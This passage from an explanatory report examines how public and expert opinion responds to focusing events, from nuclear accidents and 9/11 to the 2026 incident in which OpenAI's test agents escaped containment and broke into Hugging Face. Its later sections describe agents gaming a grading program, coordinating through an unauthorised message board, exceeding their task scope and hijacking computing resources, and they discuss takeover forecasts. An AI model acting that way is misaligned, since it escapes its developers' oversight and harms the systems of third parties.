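Fading memories of Fukushima are only part of the explanation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas scarce and expensive, which gave Germans a new reason to want nuclear power. The thermostat model also predicts that people will ask for more nuclear power as the supply falls to zero. In the formula, W rose while P fell, and we can't tell from the polls how much each contributed.

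Opinion in Japan followed a different course. In a 2007 poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, 28% of respondents wanted less nuclear power or none. In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, 41% did, and most of the rest still wanted to keep things as they were. By June, 74% told the newspaper they favoured gradually phasing out nuclear power. The questions differ, but much of the change clearly came after the first month. In early 2023, 51% supported restarting idle reactors, the first majority in an *Asahi* poll since the accident. That recovery took twelve years and came when energy was expensive.

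Fukushima barely changed Americans' support for nuclear energy in Gallup's polls. Support was 57% a few days before the accident and 57% a year later. It then fell to 44% in 2016, which Gallup linked to low petrol prices, and rose to 61% in 2025, close to the record of 62% from 2010. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025.

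| Accident and country | What the poll measured | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States | Lead of those in favour of new plants | 26 points | 1 point | 19 points after five months, 12 after nine |
| Fukushima, Germany | Share who thought the exit was right | – | 54% (June 2011) | 34% (April 2023) |
| Fukushima, United States | Share in favour of nuclear energy | 57% (March 2011) | 57% (March 2012) | 44% (2016), 61% (2025) |

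Downs's cycle explains the quick partial recovery after Three Mile Island, but not the Dutch relapse of 1987 or the slow build-up of opposition in Japan. In both Germany and the United States, energy prices seem to have affected opinion at least as much as the passage of time did.

### Liberty and security after September 2001

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, used a national survey of Americans taken soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. But people who distrusted the government were less willing to give up civil liberties for safety, however threatened they felt, and African Americans were much less willing than others.

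Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports that after the September 11 attacks, 84% of Americans were concerned about another attack, but most would not give up civil liberties for more security. Davis's book *Negative Liberty* disputes the common view that the attacks permanently changed Americans' democratic convictions.

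Pew's polls are compatible with this, though they can appear to contradict it. In September 2001, 55% of Americans thought that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, but people can think a sacrifice will be necessary and still be unwilling to make it. Pollsters can therefore report a frightened public or a defiant one in the same year, depending on how they ask.

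Pew repeated its question for years and had earlier figures for comparison. In 1997, only 29% had thought such a sacrifice necessary. By 2011 the share had fallen back to 40%, with 54% disagreeing, so roughly half of the rise had disappeared after ten years.

Support fell faster on a harsher Gallup question, which asked whether the government should take all steps necessary to prevent terrorism even if that violated people's basic civil liberties. The share saying yes fell from 47% in January 2002 to 33% that September and 25% by 2011. Much of the drop came in the first year, which is consistent with the idea that attention and fear fade quickly. Gallup began asking only after the attacks, so nobody knows whether support had returned to its level before them by 2011.

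Another of Pew's questions comes close to measuring R in Wlezien's formula. Pew asks people whether they worry more that anti-terrorism policies have not gone far enough to protect the country, or that they have gone too far in restricting civil liberties. In 2004, 49% chose "not far enough" and 29% "too far". In July 2013, weeks after Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of phone records, 35% chose "not far enough" and 47% "too far". In December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, "not far enough" led again, by 56% to 28%.

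The 2013 swing is what the thermostat model predicts when people discover that P is higher than they thought. The government had been collecting the records for years, but most people had never heard of the programme and so could not object to it. Davis and Silver's finding about trust offers another explanation, because the revelations may have made people trust the government less without changing how much security they wanted. The 2015 swing shows that a decline in fear can reverse in a few weeks.

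### Laws outlast the alarm

Within a few years of the September 11 attacks, attitudes to liberty and security had partly returned to normal, but most of the new powers remained, including the PATRIOT Act provisions that Congress kept renewing. The Transportation Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress founded after the attacks, still exist. American airports began making all passengers take off their shoes for screening in 2006, because a man had tried to blow up an aircraft with a shoe bomb in December 2001, and continued until July 2025.

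Many of the new powers never needed a vote. Davis notes that some came from executive orders, and others from rule changes that officials quietly announced in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. Unlike a law with an end date, which legislators must at least reconsider, a rule without one stays in force until someone acts to remove it.

Nuclear accidents also led to new institutions. Germany founded its ministry for the environment and nuclear safety a few weeks after Chernobyl (Vogt, 2012). After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, and that body still operates.

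Decisions to give up nuclear power have also been long-lasting, but not permanent. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum, and in 1980 its parliament decided to close all reactors by 2010. Support recovered long before that date, and in 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow new reactors at existing sites. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. Its government was planning to build new ones when the Fukushima accident happened, and voters rejected the plan three months later.

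Laws passed after an accident or attack can outlast the fear that produced them, partly because repealing a law takes more effort than forgetting the event. People who are no longer afraid don't usually campaign against the law, because they have stopped thinking about the subject. Pressure to repeal it therefore fades along with pressure to strengthen it.

Some measures also destroy what people would need to reverse them. In 2022 the German parliament amended the nuclear exit law, but only to keep the last three reactors running until April 2023. By the time most Germans wanted nuclear power back, the operators were dismantling the plants. A new majority couldn't restore those plants just by repealing the law, as it could with a law that restricted a civil liberty.

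### What a before-and-after poll cannot show

Most of these figures come from comparing polls taken before and after an event. That shows how much opinion changed, but not how much of the change the event caused. To know that, researchers need an estimate of what opinion would have been without the event.

An accident's effect on opinion cannot be separated from an existing trend with only one poll before it and one after. Suppose support for a technology is 60% in January, an accident happens in June, and support is 50% in July. If support had already been falling by 1 point a month, it would have reached 54% by July anyway, and the accident lowered it by only 4 points. Several polls before the accident would reveal the trend.

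A trend still can't separate the effect of an accident from the effects of other events in the same months. American support for nuclear power fell 13 points between the 2011 and 2016 polls, but Fukushima is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the 2012 poll found no change in the year after the accident.

The usual solution is a *comparison group* of people who resemble those affected but did not experience the event. If support falls by 10 points among those affected and by 6 in the comparison group, the estimated effect is 4 points. This works for a local event such as a flood, but it works badly for a famous accident or attack because almost everyone hears about it within hours. Polls after AI incidents have the same problem.

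Researchers can compare people who live near the event with people who live far away, but this measures only the difference between the two groups' reactions. If support falls by 15 points nearby and 10 points far away, the comparison gives an effect of 5 points, even if the accident caused the whole fall in both places. The comparisons in the debate about distance from Fukushima can therefore show who reacted more strongly, but not how large the overall reaction was.

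Asking people how their own views have changed is a poor substitute for an earlier poll. In the Dutch study of Chernobyl, how much people believed their views had changed was only weakly related to how much they had actually changed. Stockholm's residents underestimated how much their views on the congestion charge had changed. After Fukushima, people probably overestimated the change. Latré and colleagues expected them to exaggerate because the interviewer had asked about the earthquake and the nuclear accident before asking what they used to think. Bauer and colleagues conclude from polls taken at the time that people did exaggerate.

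Researchers sometimes get a better design by luck, when a survey is already under way as the event happens, as in the study of European lockdowns. This removes the effect of most slow trends, but it measures only the first days or weeks. To find out how long a shift lasts, researchers have to keep asking the same question for years, starting before they know that anything will happen.

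## Do experts change their minds after incidents in the way the public does?

In the late 1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Communist Party would still be firmly in power five years later. Almost as many said yes as said no. The party lost power in 1991, but many of those who had been wrong still believed in the theories behind their forecasts. They told Tetlock they had nearly been right, because the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded.

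Experts might learn more from an incident than the public does because they know more about it, but knowledge also helps people explain away evidence that doesn't fit their views. NASA staff were as easily impressed as students by a manager who had been lucky. Surveys of AI researchers show large changes in when they expect very capable AI and almost none in how dangerous they think it is. After the AI incidents of July 2026, most experts who commented in public saw them as support for what they already thought. The few who said they had changed their minds were already worried and became more so.

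### Nearly right, or only early

Tetlock reported the Soviet forecasts in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), along with specialists' forecasts about whether white-minority rule would survive in South Africa, whether Quebec would leave Canada and whether European monetary union would collapse. Experts who were at least 80% sure of a forecast were right only 45% of the time, hardly more often than those who said they were guessing.

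Tetlock tested whether experts learned from their mistakes by comparing how much they changed their minds with how much they should have. Before the outcome, experts stated how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. For example, an expert might be 80% sure of a theory that gives a ruling party a 90% chance of keeping power, while the rival theory gives it 30%. If the party loses power, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall from 80% to 36% under Bayes' rule. Experts whose forecasts failed lowered their confidence much less than they should have, given their own estimates.

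Some experts whose forecasts failed said that an outside shock had upset a sound forecast, or that the predicted outcome had almost happened. Others said that they were just early and the outcome would still happen, that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to count, or that they had made the safer mistake.

Any of these defences can be true. The 1991 coup, for example, might really have succeeded with better organisers. But experts used the defences selectively, which points to bias. Experts whose forecasts had failed found them much more convincing than did experts whose forecasts had come true, who seldom thought they had almost been wrong. Tetlock also described imaginary discoveries from the Kremlin archives to specialists. They judged the same research methods more harshly when the discovery went against their views.

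*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) analyzed more than 82,000 forecasts made over almost two decades by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes forecast better and changed their minds more readily when their forecasts failed.

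This test is hard to apply to AI incidents because it requires people to have recorded their predictions in advance. Few AI commentators had published a probability that an AI agent would break into another company by the summer of 2026, so nobody can calculate how much most of them should have changed their minds. Someone who says they expected it may be right, or may have hindsight bias.

### Four months of argument

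Tetlock later helped to run a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) at the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, made forecasts alone and then argued about them in teams. Prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning gave participants who disagreed a reason to persuade each other.

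At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups' forecasts had hardly converged, and Karger and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the groups had influenced each other so little.

The institute tried again with a smaller group, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best questions the participants found for dividing the two sides was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they expected even that answer to narrow the gap only slightly.

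By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress on these benchmarks, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, did so by more.

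This didn't settle the argument about extinction. Over all the short-term questions, which covered much more than AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to how much long-term risk they saw. A superforecaster can therefore accept being wrong about the pace of AI and keep the same estimate of the danger. This is partly reasonable, even though it sounds like one of Tetlock's defences, because a model can do well in a mathematics contest without being dangerous. But anyone who expected little risk this century partly because they thought AI would develop slowly should now expect somewhat more.

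### Researchers and officials after ChatGPT

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2022 survey ended a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the next took place in autumn 2023. ChatGPT's release was a focusing event, though not an incident.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
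| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The expected date moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change. Researchers' support for safety research had grown well before ChatGPT's release and hardly rose afterward.

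The stable 5% median may hide changes of opinion, because people tend to choose round numbers and a median can stay the same while individuals move in both directions. Different people answered each time, and the 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two conferences. All three surveys came long before the incidents of 2026, so they measure how researchers react to progress rather than to harm.

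Local politicians changed their minds more. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 about a year later. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties narrowed from 32 points to 16.

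The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effects up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected good effects and 35% expected bad ones. A year later, 22% expected good effects and 55% expected bad ones. Democrats still supported a wider range of specific policies than Republicans, even though the parties had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits. Across both surveys, 52% of officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

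Perhaps the officials changed more than the researchers because they learned more from ChatGPT. Researchers had been watching language models improve for years. The two surveys asked different questions, however, so this comparison is only suggestive. Hatz and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. In March 2023, between their two surveys, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The officials may have been responding to alarmed experts as much as to ChatGPT.

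### Two readings of one break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compares the episode to a Rorschach test, in which different people see different things in the same inkblot.

In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls this incident the clearest warning shot so far. The blogger Scott Alexander was less surprised. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, he treats the attack as a natural result of two things people already knew, that AIs cheat on tests and that they have become excellent hackers. But he also thinks that people miss the point if they deny that the AI went rogue and was misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour differed from what its developers intended.

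Others put the blame on OpenAI. The cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had cheated at its task rather than run amok. The writer Eryk Salvaggio makes a more detailed case in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety mechanisms to see how well they could hack. It gave them 898 puzzles, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the puzzles the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI also let them request software through an intermediary program with internet access, which they used to get out. Salvaggio concludes that people made these decisions and that talk of rogue AI lets them avoid responsibility.

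In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Higgins (2026) calls the alarmed interpretations hyperbolic. He thinks commentators uncritically accepted a story that suits AI companies because it makes their products look powerful. He cites an 11 September analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that also blamed human decisions. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replies that the attack would make little sense as marketing, because OpenAI lost control of its models, it took several days to notice that they had hacked a partner, and law enforcement became involved.

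Most of these people could accept each other's facts. Salvaggio agrees that nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, and Alexander mentions that OpenAI may have botched its test environment. It's possible both that the agents did something nobody wanted and that OpenAI was careless. They disagree more about what will happen next. If careless containment is the main problem, companies can fix it with better test environments and monitoring, but if it's the models' behaviour, a more capable model might get out of a better environment too. The incident can't show which is right, because OpenAI didn't run the same test with proper containment.

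Higgins and METR disagree on at least one matter of fact. Higgins writes that the agents were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other and that they communicated through an unauthorised message board. Some agents also noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task and went ahead anyway. METR's account is more credible on this point because its investigators had read the agents' logs and Higgins had not.

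### What METR's investigators could examine

METR sent two of its own staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and worked from about 1,300 logs of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. With so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

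The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. Higgins points out that it also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the full extent of the security breach. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

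Higgins thinks that readers should therefore be cautious about METR's conclusions. That caution is fair for claims about whether OpenAI's containment was adequate, because METR didn't investigate that. It is less warranted for METR's findings on the agents' behaviour, which was the subject of the investigation. Neither people who blame containment nor people who blame the models can use the report as evidence of whether containment was adequate. Tetlock's archive experiment suggests that readers could check themselves by asking whether six days, redactions and free access would have bothered them as much if the report had been reassuring.

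### The calls to slow down

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and counted 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The policy specialist Peter Wildeford, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, had spoken to many of them and found that they didn't want a pause.

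Nolan links the statement to the Hugging Face attack, but the statement doesn't mention it. As evidence, the statement cites companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. thezvi reprints the reasons of eight signatories. Most write about the speed of progress, competition between companies or the need to prepare. One refers to "recent events" that show alignment needs more resources, and none names Hugging Face. When Anthropic endorsed the statement, it cited its own research from the month before the attack became public. A petition this large probably also took more than a week to organise. The attack may have persuaded people to sign, but most of them seem to have had their reasons already.

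The signatories were also unusual among employees. A count cited by thezvi, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Many signatories were senior, including company founders and chief scientists. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that sceptics and academics had once led the campaign for a slowdown, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the petition's wording. The petition shows that a slowdown had become a respectable subject inside these companies, but not how many employees had changed their minds.

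Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Companies would continue training models throughout his plan, which would begin with outside evaluators working inside each company. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek a global agreement.

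Two things convinced Amodei. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved in a way that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. He admits that nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over huge numbers of computers across the internet. This is the "almost happened" kind of near miss, which made participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments more careful.

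Amodei's argument assumes that better models will be as misaligned as these were, which the incident alone can't confirm. He also runs a company that would gain if its rivals had to slow down with it. On the other hand, he says similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic, and he wants every AI company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

### Who changed position?

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's two investigators, gives the clearest account of being wrong, listing five mistaken assumptions. For example, Cotra had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but about 1,200 had been communicating and 700 had joined the attack. Cotra had also thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but most were trying to learn how to fool the program that marked it.

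Such corrections are rare and valuable, but all five made the incident look worse to someone who already took AI takeover risk seriously. Cotra now thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover, but nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. Judging how close an event came to happening requires a theory of how it would have happened, which is why Tetlock's specialists could disagree for years about how close the 1991 coup came to succeeding.

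| | Position before the incident | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Expected a small, uncoordinated escape | Sees a major warning shot, perhaps the last clear one |
| Amodei | Wanted binding regulation | Also wants companies to slow down |
| thezvi | Against forcing a slowdown yet, in favour of preparing for one | Thinks OpenAI may have to stop and fix its models, and that preparation is more urgent |
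| Salvaggio | Blamed the people who design AI systems, not a machine "mind" | The same |

Amodei's change is larger than it may look, but the incident explains only part of it. In June he had already called for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. In 2023 he and Altman had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026 he had considered the risk high for years, but his support for a costly measure grew.

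Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. This is a real argument, and it would apply equally to someone with no reputation to protect. Supporters of the 2023 pause could still call it convenient, since it lets him change his policy without having been wrong. In an interview accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he did admit one mistake, saying he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress.

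Only one of these people, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put numbers on a change of mind, and he was responding mainly to the petition. According to thezvi, he revised his published probabilities for how the world will handle AI and became more optimistic because so many employees had signed. An incident can therefore make an expert more hopeful if other people respond to it well.

None of these writers switched camps. Bauer and colleagues suggest something similar about whole countries, which interpreted the Fukushima accident through arguments they already had. These writers are weak evidence about experts in general, though, because people with strong opinions are the most likely to publish them. A researcher who became slightly more or less worried in July 2026 had little reason to write an essay about it.

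Only a panel survey could measure that kind of change, and no panel data are available for the lab employees who signed the petition, AI researchers as a group, or the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of experts in 2025, so it could measure the change on any question it asked both before and after July 2026.

Some of the 2026 commentators have at least made forecasts with dates. At the end of August, Cotra thought that within six months the best AI agents would probably be able to run and sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months runs until September 2027. Both forecasts are about what AI will be *able* to do, so a year without incidents wouldn't refute them unless tests also showed that the models lacked those abilities.

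## What did the AI incidents of 2026 do to public opinion?

In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems, and other developers later reported similar cases. Quinnipiac asked the question again in late September, and 53% gave that answer.

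This is the clearest before-and-after comparison for the incidents, and it shows no rise in hostility to AI. Other polls from September and October reported growing worry, but by then the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, an election was approaching, and opposition to new data centres had grown. The incidents may have mattered more to people who knew the details. In focus groups, hearing about the break-in, which was new to most participants, made talk of catastrophe much more believable.

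### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, but did not know whose model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

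The damage was limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, but didn't affect its products or customer data. OpenAI locked away the model that had done most of the hacking, delayed some training runs and described the incident as a "warning shot".

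The break-in was an incident but also something of a near miss, since agents with that much access could have done far more damage. The role of luck in avoiding that damage is debatable, because Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the attack on its systems when OpenAI got in touch.

The public learned all this in stages. On 30 July, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. OpenAI's full account, published on 26 August, revealed that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that Anthropic and Meta made similar admissions about their own systems. A poll taken in mid-August therefore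 came after the first disclosure but before some of the most damaging details, so polls cannot be divided into "before" and "after" at a single date.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

Only a few pollsters have asked the same question more than once in the relevant period. A dash in the table means no figure is available for those months.

| Pollster and answer | 2025 | February–March 2026 | May–July 2026 | August–September 2026 |
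|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% | – | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | – | Below 39% | – | 36%, then 39% |
| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% | – | 39% | – |
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative | – | 42% | 39% | – |
| Annenberg: the government has done too little to regulate AI | – | 65% | 68% | – |
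| Annenberg: I oppose new data centres in my area | – | 49% | 61% | – |

The Quinnipiac series has the most reliable figures from before and after the disclosure. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March, surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone. A second poll with the same title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, surveyed 1,202. The margins of error are 3.3 and 3.5 points, or about 4.8 points for the difference between the polls, so the true change in hostility was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A large increase is very unlikely, but the polls could have missed a small one.

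The question also may be poorly suited to detecting the effect of a break-in, because it is about daily life. A person could become much more afraid of AI agents that hack companies while still finding AI useful for homework and recipes. One would expect a larger change in answers about whether AI might threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac did not ask about that in March.

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. In September, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% thought so, the highest figure so far and up from 36% in August. A single poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance. It is also hard to attribute the rise to the July disclosure, because the August poll was taken after the disclosure too. OpenAI's fuller account and the industry's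 calls for a slowdown came later and are at least as likely to explain the September high.

Two YouGov reports from September also suggest that public concern about AI is rising. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a survey from 18 to 21 September. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its findings as a response to that week's warnings about AI rather than to the break-in two months earlier.

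*Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 Americans, conducted between 12 and 18 October. Respondents viewed AI more negatively than those in Pew's earlier surveys, and more of them worried that it was moving too fast. Because the sample is large and random, this change deserves more weight than the Reuters/Ipsos change. But Park highlights sharp rises in the shares who expected AI to harm the environment and schools, with young adults driving the increase, and it isn't obvious that incidents in which agents broke into a company's servers would make people more worried about schools.

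These results are compatible, since perceived risk may have risen in September while people's overall judgement of AI in their own lives did not change. The polls provide no good evidence that the incidents moved opinion by 10 or 15 points, as the Three Mile Island accident moved Americans' views on new nuclear plants.

### Most of the souring came before July

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who expected more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%, and fewer people had no opinion. In September 2026, the share expecting more harm was 9 points above its 2025 level, but the whole rise had happened by March, so comparing only the 2025 and September polls could lead someone to blame the incidents for it.

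Gallup (2026) found a similar change in its surveys with Bentley University. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. The direction is clearer over the longer period covered by Pew surveys. People who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026 (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

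Public opinion was more stable in the spring and early summer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 1,241 people took part in both waves. Neither their expectations of AI's impact on the country nor their views on regulation changed significantly between the waves. The second wave ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement.

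Individuals' answers changed more than the totals did. The correlation between people's answers about AI's impact in the two waves was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Many people had therefore changed their views within four months without any major incident, but the shifts in each direction nearly cancelled out. If a pollster had asked them in August whether they had changed their minds since the spring, some could truthfully have said yes, and a journalist might have attributed the change to the Hugging Face incident.

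### Why single polls can't show a shift

In the autumn, newspapers published many polls with striking numbers but no earlier results to compare them with. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered one such poll, by Politico. The "now" in its title implies a change, which a single poll can't establish.

The most quoted figure came from Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Concern can reach this level without events like the summer's. In December 2025, seven months before the break-in, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. The countries and the questions differ, so this doesn't prove that American concern was just as high in 2025.

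An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos dealt more directly with the subject of the incidents. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many jobs disappearing and 33% for human extinction. Hacking may well have ranked first because of the break-in, but the long history of hacking by humans could also explain it.

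Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. Even after two months of news about agents that escaped from tests, 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents.

Answers to poll questions about the pace of AI development depend heavily on wording. Hendrix (2026) collected the exact text of five such questions in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

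| Pollster and date (2026) | What people agreed with | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Companies should slow down or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | – | – |
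| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

CBS News and Quinnipiac asked about slowing or stopping AI development less than two weeks apart, and their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac's wording gave a reason for stopping and implied that the stop would be temporary, while the CBS wording did neither. In the CBS poll, 12% chose to stop development, against 30% in Quinnipiac's. A writer could pick two rows that show concern rising by 12 points since January (Fox to *The Economist*) or falling by 4 (Fox to CBS), but neither comparison is meaningful.

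How pollsters find respondents also matters. Roser uses only surveys that recruit people at random, because panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results, and this excludes the YouGov polls. But if such a panel is biased in the same way every month, its trend may be informative even when its percentages are wrong, so YouGov's reports of rising concern are still some evidence.

### What happens when people hear the story

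On 28 and 29 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the research firm Engagious began testing arguments for AI regulation on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In a *dial test*, participants turn a dial to show how they are responding to a script from moment to moment as they listen. The first script presented warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

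For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both conservatives and liberals. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They compared it with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Participants who might have dismissed future dangers as scaremongering now had a real case to think about.

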